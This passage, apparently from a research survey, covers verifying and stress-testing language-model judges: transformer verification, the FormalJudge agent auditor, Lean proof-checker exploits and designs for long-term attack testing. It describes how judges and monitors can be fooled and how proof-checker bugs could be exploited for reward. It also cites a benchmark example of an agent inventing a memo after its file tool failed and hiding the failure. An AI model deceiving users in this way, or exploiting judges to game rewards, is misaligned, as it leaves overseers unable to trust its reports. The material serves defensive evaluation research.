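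Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that approximating these products often causes false alarms, where the verifier cannot confirm a property that is true. They express tighter bounds on the products in terms of ReLUs, which lets them use existing methods for ReLUs.

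The other reason is softmax, the function that turns attention scores $s_j$ into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

Every weight depends on every score, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has bounded the weight of word A between 0.5 and 0.7, B between 0.2 and 0.5, and C between 0.1 and 0.3. A must have the largest weight, because A takes at least 0.5 and C at least 0.1, which leaves at most 0.4 for B. A verifier that doesn't use the sum can't prove this, because the separate ranges allow A and B to tie at 0.5.

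*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the exact worst case when each score can vary independently within its range. For $K$ word-pieces, the method checks $K + 1$ candidates instead of $2^K$. On small networks that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, it raised the share of certified inputs from 20.3% to 77.8% at one setting. The paper also proves that no method can get a better bound from the score ranges alone, so tighter bounds will need information about how the scores vary together.

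Longer inputs often make certification harder. In artificial tests of attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18.0% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Loose bounds explain only part of this decline, because the average safety margin left by the best attack also fell, from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, so there was less to certify. But on the handwritten digits, networks with 49 tokens did better than those with 16. A judge may have to read thousands of tokens, far more than in any of these tests.

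*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines how the distance to a changed word affects verification in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. For two older designs, the largest change that interval bounds could certify collapsed as the changed word moved further back in the text. It did not collapse for two newer designs that update each memory value separately. None of these networks is a transformer, but the result suggests that developers could make verification easier by choosing a suitable architecture.

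Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict are even harder to verify. Each word-piece the model writes becomes part of its input, so a small change in the original input can alter one word and then everything that follows. A verifier would have to cover every text the judge might write. With just two possible word-pieces at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) such texts. The GPT-2 certificates cover only a single step. Reward models that output a number and judges that answer in one word avoid this problem, so they are the best candidates for verification.

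### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst attack that a search finds, whereas certified training reduces an upper limit that a verifier calculates. The true worst case lies between the two:

$$\ell_{\text{attack found}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{true worst case}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{verifier's bound}}$$

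Lowering the right-hand side leads to guarantees, but it also penalises the network for looseness in the verifier's bounds, which tends to reduce accuracy. A common compromise is to train on a weighted average of the left and right sides.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change to the pixels.

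| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training to withstand changes four times as large lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. At the smaller setting, the wider network was slightly more accurate but had lower certified accuracy. It also had more cases that verification couldn't settle, which could explain the whole difference in certified accuracy, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. The loss of accuracy might be quite different for a language-model judge, but a judge that lost close to 26 points would be of little use, even if it were secure.

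### Proofs about parts of a model

Biskupski and Kleber consider the formal verification of language models infeasible because the models are non-deterministic. The models' size is a stronger reason. Randomness enters when a model picks a word from the probabilities it has calculated, and a verifier can prove bounds on those probabilities. Developers can also turn the random choice off, as Biskupski and Kleber did in most of their tests. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports that existing approaches to verifying language models rely mainly on testing. It proposes a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of texts, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't prove anything about every input.

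Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model because the bounds become too loose, so they prove narrower properties of single layers. To learn which concepts a model is processing, researchers often replace part of a layer with a simpler, more readable network. Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how far such a replacement can differ from the original over a set of similar inputs. They did this mainly for GPT-2, which took about 1.4 minutes per input and layer on a laptop, but also for parts of larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B. Training one replacement to be easier to verify lowered its guaranteed limit by about 90%.

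Proofs like these could help a developer who inspects a judge's internal workings to detect manipulation, but they don't limit the judge's verdict. To limit the verdict, Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by proving that every possible output of one block falls within the set of inputs already verified for the next. They have not yet achieved this, and at one layer of GPT-2 the verified set was about five times too small. These sets also come from sampled sentences, so an attacker's text could fall outside them.

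Even a better verifier cannot prove that a model is robust if it isn't. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. A judge this sensitive to wording needs to be fixed before anyone can prove it robust.

Judges that screen another model's work from outside also face theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models a filter cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model, and that in some settings no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs. The proofs use artificial models, so they don't show that any particular judge will fail, but they do rule out a guarantee that covers every model.

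### Defining a bad answer

Even a verifier that could handle a judge of any size would need to be told what to prove. The obvious property is that bad answers score low:

$$\forall y: \;\; q(x, y) \le q_{\text{low}} \;\Rightarrow\; J_\theta(x, y) \le s$$

For most written work, though, nobody can define the true quality $q$ mathematically. A developer could use a second network to stand in for $q$, but the proof would then show only that the judge agrees with that network. A bad answer that both networks overrate would still pass, just as faults shared by Adv-RM's two reward models do.

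Another option is to start from examples. For the competition's sentence classifiers, the designers took sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variants of each with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and converted them to embeddings. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those embeddings. However, a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. Ladner and Althoff build their sets from dictionary synonyms. This has a similar problem, because a synonym may fit the wrong sense of a word such as "culture", for which their dictionary lists eight senses.

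Some kinds of bad answer have an exact definition, such as any single token other than the correct result of a mathematics problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a developer can run the judge on every such answer to a given question. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, and rejects them all, this proves that no answer of this kind can fool it on that question, without a special verifier. This check would have covered several of the empty answers that fooled the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Two-token answers would require ten billion runs per question, so a verifier that could bound many answers at once would be useful.

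A developer can also specify how verdicts should relate to one another without defining quality. For example, swapping the order of two answers should not change which one wins, and adding meaningless text should never raise a score. The competition's new format for writing properties can express such comparisons because it can describe several runs of the same network. These properties would rule out some known attacks, but a judge can satisfy them and still be easy to fool. For instance, a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same winner in either order.

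When a task has exact requirements, proving that the submitted answer meets them may be easier than proving anything about the judge.

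## FormalJudge, which derives its verdict by formal proof

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, apply this idea to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as booking systems and file readers. An ordinary judge reads the record of what the agent did and gives an overall verdict. FormalJudge instead asks a language model small factual questions about the record, and logic software derives the verdict from the answers. It proves nothing about the language model itself, so it avoids having to bound a large network's output.

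### From an instruction to a verdict

In the paper's short example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay from March 15. FormalJudge then takes four steps:

1. A language model breaks the instruction into small claims that the record can settle. Here they concern whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
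2. A program reads any values that the record holds in a fixed format, such as prices and dates. A language model settles the remaining claims, and for each one it sees only the part of the record that seems relevant.
3. A language model writes rules that combine the claims, in a programming language called Dafny that has a built-in verifier.
4. Dafny passes the rules to Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold, and Z3 returns the verdict.

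Let $c$ be the total cost, $b$ the budget, $h$ the check-in date and $a$ the arrival date, and let $F$ mean that the trip includes a flight. The rule is

$$(c \le b) \;\land\; (F \Rightarrow h \ge a)$$

The cost of $750 is within the budget, but March 15 is earlier than March 16, so the booking fails.

This verdict is right, but the rule is slightly looser than the user's request because it accepts any check-in date from March 16 onwards. If the agent had booked a hotel from March 18, the traveller would have had no hotel for two nights, and Z3 would still have proved that the booking followed the rule.

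### A memo about a file the agent never read

A longer example comes from Deceivers, a benchmark of 200 tasks that tests whether agents invent results when their tools fail. In it, a user asks for a policy memo on the three most contentious dilemmas in a PDF briefing about media ethics. The file reader returns an error about a missing software component. The agent writes a polished memo anyway, with sections on topics like whether reporting on misinformation helps spread it, and never mentions that it couldn't open the file.

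For this benchmark, FormalJudge has a fixed list of 15 yes-or-no questions, and three of them decide the case. The language model finds that a tool failed ($E$ is true), that the agent produced substantive content ($S$ is true) and that it did not disclose any problem ($D$ is false). One of five patterns of deception is

$$E \land S \land \neg D$$

All three conditions hold, so the verdict is "deceptive". A plain language-model judge and one that reasoned step by step both called the same agent honest. A judge given worked examples reached the correct verdict, but one of its examples also showed a PDF reader failing because of a missing component, followed by invented figures.

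The logic in this case is a single line that any programming language could evaluate. According to the paper's settings, FormalJudge compiles the Dafny program to Python for speed on this benchmark, so the verdict probably comes from running the program.

### What the proof covers

Write $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_n$ for the answers that FormalJudge extracts, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for the true answers and $\Phi$ for the rule. The logic software guarantees that the verdict equals $\Phi(\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_n)$. For the verdict to be wrong, either the rule or at least one answer must be wrong, so

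$$\Pr(\text{wrong verdict}) \;\le\; \Pr(\Phi \text{ is wrong}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\hat f_i \ne f_i)$$

If the rule and each of three answers are wrong 5% of the time, the verdict could be wrong up to 20% of the time, even though the final step never fails. Under attack, the error rates for single questions could be much higher. An agent that wrote the memo could escape the pattern above by causing the model to give a wrong answer about any one of the pattern's three conditions. For example, the model might count a vague caveat as disclosing the problem. Another pattern covers agents that admit a problem and then fabricate an answer, but it relies on the model to detect the fabrication.

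Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to breaking down the instruction and reading the record. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that combine a model with a solver in general, where only the solver's decision is sound.

The choice of rule can change the verdict. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency. One version of the rule requires the agent to warn the user and ask for confirmation first, while another requires only the confirmation. An agent that asked for confirmation without a warning would fail the first version and pass the second, and the software could prove both verdicts.

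Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two models translate the same entry criteria into matching Dafny rules, using criteria from 96 clinical trials. The translations matched 59.3% of the time when the same model did both, and 34.4% of the time for the strongest pair of models. Some disagreement was expected because one translator was told to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended. But when both started from the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 translations matched at the first attempt, so most of the difficulty was in reading the text.

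A rule can also be missing. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a program with eight fixed rules on faulty agent records. The program caught every fault of four types but none of two others, which no rule covered. A rule written afterwards for one of those two types caught all 50 faults of that type, but also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed.

The model that writes FormalJudge's rules may also decide the case itself. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked models to translate puzzles and scheduling problems into programs that would solve them. In 85% of cases the models started solving the problem in their own reasoning, and 9% of the working programs used part of the resulting answer. Nineteen programs simply printed a wrong answer, whereas 32% of the programs that did their own search recovered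 from a wrong answer in the reasoning. Hiding the problem's values behind placeholders removed 97% of this behaviour without lowering accuracy. FormalJudge could take a similar precaution by having the model write the rules before it sees the agent's record.

### Results on three benchmarks

Besides Deceivers, Zhou and colleagues used Agent-SafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, and VitaBench, which tests whether they follow users' constraints when ordering food or booking travel. Seven models acted as agents and Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over the seven agents.

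| Judging method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 58.9% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| With worked examples | 59.8% | 64.9% | 69.4% |
| With a neatly structured record | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| With generated Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

The paper reports an average gain of 16.6 points over the plain judge, although its published scores give an average gain of 17.7. The gain over generated Python checks is about 11 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this second gain to mathematical proof, because a Python script may contain bugs and tests only particular cases. But each verdict concerns only one finished record, and Python and Dafny must return the same verdict when given the same answers and rule. The gain must therefore come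 from differences in the answers or the rules.

On Deceivers, the instructions for the Python method already listed the main things to check, including whether the agent disclosed failures. A short script has trouble detecting whether a memo admits a problem, while FormalJudge can use a language model to check. That probably explains much of the difference in results. The appendix also describes a judge that extracts facts and then reasons about them without formal logic. This would have been a good comparison, but it is missing from the main results. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that, in legal reasoning, a model reasoning in a formal style on its own did better than a model paired with a solver, which also suggests that structure can help without a proof.

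The reference verdicts limit what these scores can show. Most came from a majority vote of three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For VitaBench, the appendix lists only Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge. On Deceivers, the researchers deliberately broke the tools and expected an agent to be judged deceptive if it gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. FormalJudge's rule $E \land S \land \neg D$ is almost the same definition, whereas the plain judge was only asked whether the agent was honest. The gain was largest on Deceivers, as this overlap would lead one to expect.

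The same caution applies to the paper's result on small judges. With FormalJudge, a Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate when judging agents with 72 billion. Ordinary judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. So a small model can usefully answer narrow questions about a much larger one's record, but here people had already worked out which questions to ask.

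### Eight judges and 348 attacks

To test robustness, Zhou and colleagues started from 164 actions by a GPT-5 agent on VitaBench tasks. GPT-4.1 inserted violations using 14 set strategies, and GPT-5 confirmed 348 of the results as real violations. They fall into four levels. At the lowest, the attack changes only the details of an action, for example so that it breaks the budget. The next level makes the agent's explanation disagree with its action, the one above that exploits the surrounding context, and the highest spreads the attack over several rounds of conversation. (The main text defines the levels differently, from simple omissions to elaborate deception.)

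The eight judge models were GPT-5.2, Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four sizes of Qwen2.5. FormalJudge's detection rate stayed fairly stable across the levels for all eight. The ordinary methods' rates varied much more, and with some of the Qwen models they detected fewer than 25% of the violations. More elaborate attacks were often easier to detect because they left more traces.

Every item in this test was a violation, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A separate test on the original 164 actions, of which 46 were violations, also counted false alarms. It used F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct. FormalJudge beat the best ordinary method with all eight models, by as much as 245% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But F1 cannot exceed 1, so the ordinary method must have scored 0.29 or less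 with that model, which is worse than the 0.44 a judge would have scored by flagging every action.

The version of FormalJudge tested on VitaBench is also only partly formal. It combines a Dafny check with a language model's reading of the record, and another language model merges the two into the final verdict. The detection rates therefore measure a mixed system whose last step has no guarantee.

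### Is FormalJudge immune to manipulation?

Zhou and colleagues call their method immune to persuasion and to changes in the attack surface. They argue that the verifier uses only facts from actions and observations and ignores the agent's explanations.

This is a fair description of values that a program reads from a trustworthy record. The date in a booking system stays the same however an agent describes the booking. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) supports relying on such records. Its automated attacker knew which warning signs a wording-based defence looked for, and succeeded as often as it would have with no defence. The same attacker never succeeded against a defence that checked what the agent had done, but it had not adapted to that defence.

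The claim is wrong for facts that a language model has to read. In 12 of the 15 questions on Deceivers, the model reads text that the agent wrote, and six of those include the agent's intermediate steps. Files and emails in the record may also contain hostile text from outsiders, as in the attacks on Gemini.

The study includes no attacker adapted to this step. GPT-4.1 inserted violations into the record, but the paper describes no search for text that would make the model misread a claim, and every judge faced the same 348 attacks. This static test supports the narrower conclusion that FormalJudge detected these attacks consistently.

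In another experiment, agents did see the rules, because FormalJudge listed the conditions they had broken after each failure and let them try again, for up to three rounds. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's from 30.8% to 49.4%. A separate model, ShieldAgent, made the final pass-or-fail decisions, so the gains are some evidence that the agents became safer rather than only learning to satisfy FormalJudge's rules. But these agents were trying to comply, and a dishonest agent could use the same feedback to learn which claims to change.

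Showing the model only part of the record can also hide details it needs. On Deceivers, FormalJudge gives the model at most 1,500 characters of a file. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave judges shortened agent records. When a single summary action replaced several detailed ones, 31% of previously correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. Across all their shortening methods, restoring the missing detail fixed 85.5% of the failures. FormalJudge tries to keep the relevant parts, so it may lose less, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

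### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

In mathematics, a program can make the whole judgement once people have agreed on the exact theorem. Lean, a widely used language for this, has a small core program called the kernel that checks every step of a proof. If $K$ is the checker, $T$ the theorem and $\pi$ the submitted proof, a sound checker guarantees

$$\forall \pi: \;\; K(T, \pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; T \text{ is true}$$

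The guarantee from formal proof covers submissions of any length and content, unlike a certificate from randomised smoothing. Flattery and confident wording have no effect, because no language model reads the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can build on a formalised result wherever it appeared. OpenAI fully formulated its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026).

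Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language-model judge was right 84.5% of the time about whether a Lean statement matched its ordinary-language version, but only about half of the graduate-level statements it flagged were wrong. Rute (2025), writing in a forum for Lean users, argues for clearly specified target theorems that people can check. If a person fixes the theorem in advance, an attacker who supplies only the proof can't exploit a bad translation, but if the attacker also supplies the translation, a judge that reads it is open to attack again.

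The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the fault was reported, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The exploit worked even with Comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel fault and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw outside the kernel.

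These faults matter for reinforcement learning because a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit one. But they are easier to repair than a language-model judge's weaknesses. If the checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, it certainly has a bug, and the developers can recheck old proofs after fixing it. When a language-model judge overrates an essay, people may disagree about whether it made a mistake, and it may still overrate similar essays after retraining.

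### Essays, advice and law

How much of a verdict a developer can make formal depends on the task.

| Task | What a program can settle | What a person or language model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a fixed theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal theorem says what people meant |
| Trip booking | Prices, dates and whether they meet the rules | Whether the rules match the request |
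| Report after a tool failure | Whether the tool returned an error | Whether the report is substantive and admits the failure |
| Essay or advice | Length, arithmetic and whether quotations match their sources | Whether the reasoning is sound and the advice is good |

Law falls in between. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) pairs language models with a solver for legal questions, but it covers only statutes and leaves case law and open-textured standards, such as reasonableness, to future work.

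A developer could split an essay's quality into 20 yes-or-no questions and combine the answers with a proved formula. The proof would cover little more than adding up the answers. A language model would still have to answer questions such as whether the main argument is convincing, and an attacker could try to mislead it on each one.

Later systems divide the work in a similar way. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses a solver to check whether each step of an argument follows from its premises, while a language-model judge assesses whether the explanations behind it are well grounded. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that the steps of an agent's plan fit together, assuming that the model carries out each step correctly. Afterwards, programs check the results where they can, and a language-model judge checks requirements that are stated only in words. Plans that passed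 the formal check outperformed those that failed it by 11.94% on average, so even a conditional proof can help find bad plans.

For an essay, the most practical use of formal checks is probably as a veto:

$$\text{accept}(y) = V(y) \land \big(J_\theta(x, y) \ge s\big)$$

Here $V$ requires the essay to pass every formal check, and $s$ is the judge's pass mark. An essay with a misquotation would fail whatever score the judge gave it. A worthless essay with accurate quotations would pass the formal checks, so only the judge could reject it.

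## How to test whether a judge stays robust over time

A language-model judge still has to make much of the decision when it assesses essays and advice, and only repeated attacks over months or years can show how long its defences last. Maloyan and Namiot called for such tests in 2025. Al Masoud and colleagues found no standard way of evaluating judges' security in the literature they reviewed, and they don't include testing over time in their list of open problems. Researchers who build malware detectors have worked on a similar problem for longer, and their methods are a useful starting point.

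### Lessons from malware detectors

Published malware detectors have had F1 scores as high as 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that many such scores were too high because researchers had ignored the programs' dates. When researchers split a collection of programs at random, the detector trains on some programs that are newer than those in the test set. It has then usually seen a relative of each malicious program in the test, which it would not have in real use.

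Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a well-known detector, had an F1 of 0.85 with random splits but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested only on later ones.

They set three rules for a fair test, all of which also suit judges:

1. All training examples must be older than all test examples. A developer may retrain a judge only on attacks found before the test date.
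2. Malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, and a judge could do the same with old and new writing styles.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malicious examples. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of honest answers. If half of all answers are attacks, that is one honest answer rejected for every 50 attacks. If 1% are attacks, it is about two honest answers for every attack.

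To summarise performance over time, Kan and colleagues average the score across $N$ test periods:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{P_k + P_{k+1}}{2}$$

Here $P_k$ is the F1 in period $k$. The table shows this average over 48 months for Drebin and for a neural network that uses the same features. When the researchers labelled only some of each month's apps, they chose those the detector classified with the least confidence.

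| Apps labelled each month for retraining | Labels over 48 months | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought almost half the benefit of labelling them all. An average company can label an estimated 80 apps a day, so 1% would take 25 days and all of them almost seven years. Labelling so few cases might work less well for a judge under attack, because a successful attack can make the judge confident in the wrong verdict, and the developer would then not select that case for labelling.

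An average over time can also hide a steep drop. Without retraining, Drebin averaged 0.75 in the first three months and 0.14 in the last three. Attackers can concentrate on the period when a judge is weakest, so test results should include the score for the worst period as well as the average.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of language models. It collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and ordered them by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%.

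However, people wrote these jailbreaks to get past chatbots, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. The study therefore measures how attacks drift over time rather than how attackers adapt to the detector. If an attack did fool the detector, the detector would label it harmless, and the mislabelled attack would be added to the next week's training data. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on the detector's own labels fails against completely new attacks.

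### Two judges and informed attackers

Durable robustness can mean that an unchanged judge holds up or that a regularly retrained one does, so a test needs both. They would start with the same weights. The developer would leave one frozen and maintain the other. Every six months, say, the testers would run a round with these steps:

1. Give the attackers a full description of the defence and at least as much access to each judge as real attackers would have.
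2. Set the same budgets as in every earlier round.
3. Let the attackers use any method published since the last round, and rerun all the old attacks as well.
4. Measure the best attacks on new tasks that the attackers have not seen.
5. Measure each judge's accuracy on recent honest answers.
6. Give the developer some of the successful attacks to use in repairing the maintained judge, and keep the rest hidden for later rounds.

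Rerunning old attacks shows whether a repair has reopened an old weakness. It also guards against a poor search for new attacks, since attacks adapted to Gemini's defences sometimes did worse than older ones.

At each budget, a judge's result for the round is the success rate of the best attack, old or new. The frozen judge's true rate can't fall, because attackers can always reuse an old method. If its measured rate falls by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the test, and if it rises, attackers have improved. The gap between the frozen and maintained judges on the same date shows what maintenance has achieved. An undefended judge would be a useful third target, because if attackers can't beat it, they are too weak for their results to reveal much about the other two.

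Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. They note that one popular attack runs the target model 256,000 times per prompt by default, while another asks it for at most 60 replies. A test that lasts years should fix both the number of queries and the amount of money, because the same money will probably buy more computing power later. A developer can limit queries but not how much an attacker spends practising privately.

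The software also needs to stay the same between rounds. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the same Llama model with small differences in formatting, numerical precision and allowed characters. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these settings, but the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A change that large could easily look like a year of decline in the judge.

### What to record

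The testers should first decide what counts as a success. Every judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer by mistake. If that happens 2% of the time, 100 ordinary wrong answers will probably produce a "success" without any attack. A better target is a reusable attack, for example one that works on at least 10% of new tasks and clearly more often than plain wrong answers do. The test would then record:

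- the success rate at each budget;
- the time and money that attackers needed to find the first reusable attack;
- the time and money from each repair to the next reusable attack.

If a round ends before anyone finds an attack, the testers should still record a result, such as "more than 180 days". Leaving the round out would make the judge look weaker than it is, because only the attacks that succeeded quickly would count.

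The table uses invented numbers to show how results might look. The limit for durable robustness is 15% attack success. The last column applies to the maintained judge.

| Month | Frozen judge, 100 queries | Frozen judge, 10,000 queries | Maintained judge, 100 queries | Maintained judge, 10,000 queries | Maintained judge, accuracy on honest answers | From last repair to next reusable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
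| 0 | 2% | 9% | 2% | 9% | 91% | No repair yet |
| 6 | 5% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 91% | 40 days, $3,000 |
| 12 | 14% | 41% | 3% | 12% | 89% | 45 days, $9,000 |
| 18 | 22% | 58% | 2% | 10% | 84% | 43 days, $26,000 |

In this example, the frozen judge exceeds the limit by month 6 at the larger budget and by month 18 at the smaller one. The maintained judge stays within the limit at both budgets. With 500 tasks per round, its variation between 9% and 12% could easily be due to chance.

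The attackers' spending rises almost ninefold, so finding a new attack has become much more expensive, even though the time from repair to the next attack hardly changes. That time depends on how many people are trying, and on its own it might suggest that each repair blocks only the attacks already known. The maintained judge also loses seven points of accuracy on honest answers, so part of its robustness may come from rejecting more answers of every kind.

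### No successes in 1,000 attempts

A round in which every attack fails is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 1,000 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that 95% confidence leaves open is the one at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

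At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a $1 - 0.05 = 95\%$ chance of at least one success, so the clean result does not show that the judge would withstand them. The upper limit after $n$ attempts with no successes is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

Even the 0.3% upper limit assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten testers each try 100 variations of a different idea, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent attempts and the upper limit rises to 26%.

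An adaptive attacker creates a further problem. The overall rate in a test is an average over kinds of attack,

$$p = \sum_m w_m \, p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the success rate of kind $m$ and $w_m$ is its share of the attempts. The testers' choices determine the shares, but a real attacker can change them. Suppose that one kind of attack always works but makes up only one in 1,000 of the attempts. A test of 1,000 random attempts has a 37% chance of missing it completely. An attacker who discovers it will use nothing else and succeed every time. The 0.3% limit was correct for the testers' mixture of attacks, but it says nothing about this attacker's.

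Testers can reduce the problem by recruiting people with different methods and rewarding new kinds of attack more than repeated ones. They can't eliminate it, though. Anthropic found that an automated attack defeated classifiers that had withstood long human testing. If a round of testing turns up no successful attacks, testers can conclude only that those attackers found none with that budget by that date.

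### When the measuring judge is wrong

Testers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded, meaning that the judge gave a high score to an answer that didn't deserve it. For mathematics, a program can often check whether the score was deserved. For essays, testers need people or a second language-model judge, which I'll call the measuring judge.

 

The measuring judge can make the same mistakes as the judge under test. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this distorts results. An attack that fools both judges has succeeded, but the test may record it as a failure. If a defence uses the measuring judge as its own filter, the defence will get a perfect score whatever it lets through.

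*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how large such errors can be in tests of chatbots. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. They kept the responses that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful, and collected 6,642 human labels for them. People considered only 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other published judges then assessed the responses. Their average accuracy was either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), little better than chance.

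The selection makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, before labelling began. But the remaining responses determine a reported attack success rate, so the result is still serious.

Such errors favour attacks that make many attempts. If a measuring judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. One of the five attacks, best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false successes. In a test over time, a single false success would also make the recorded time of the first real success wrong.

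The paper proposes several remedies. The simplest is to multiply the reported rate by the measuring judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

At 22% precision, only 22% of the reported successes are real, so a reported success rate of 90% becomes about 20%. The corrected rate still leaves out any successes that StrongREJECT missed, which the study could not estimate because nobody labelled the responses StrongREJECT had marked as safe.

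Another remedy is to collect several reported successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being real, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is real. The chances are probably not independent, though, because a judge that misreads one response will often misread similar ones. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong.

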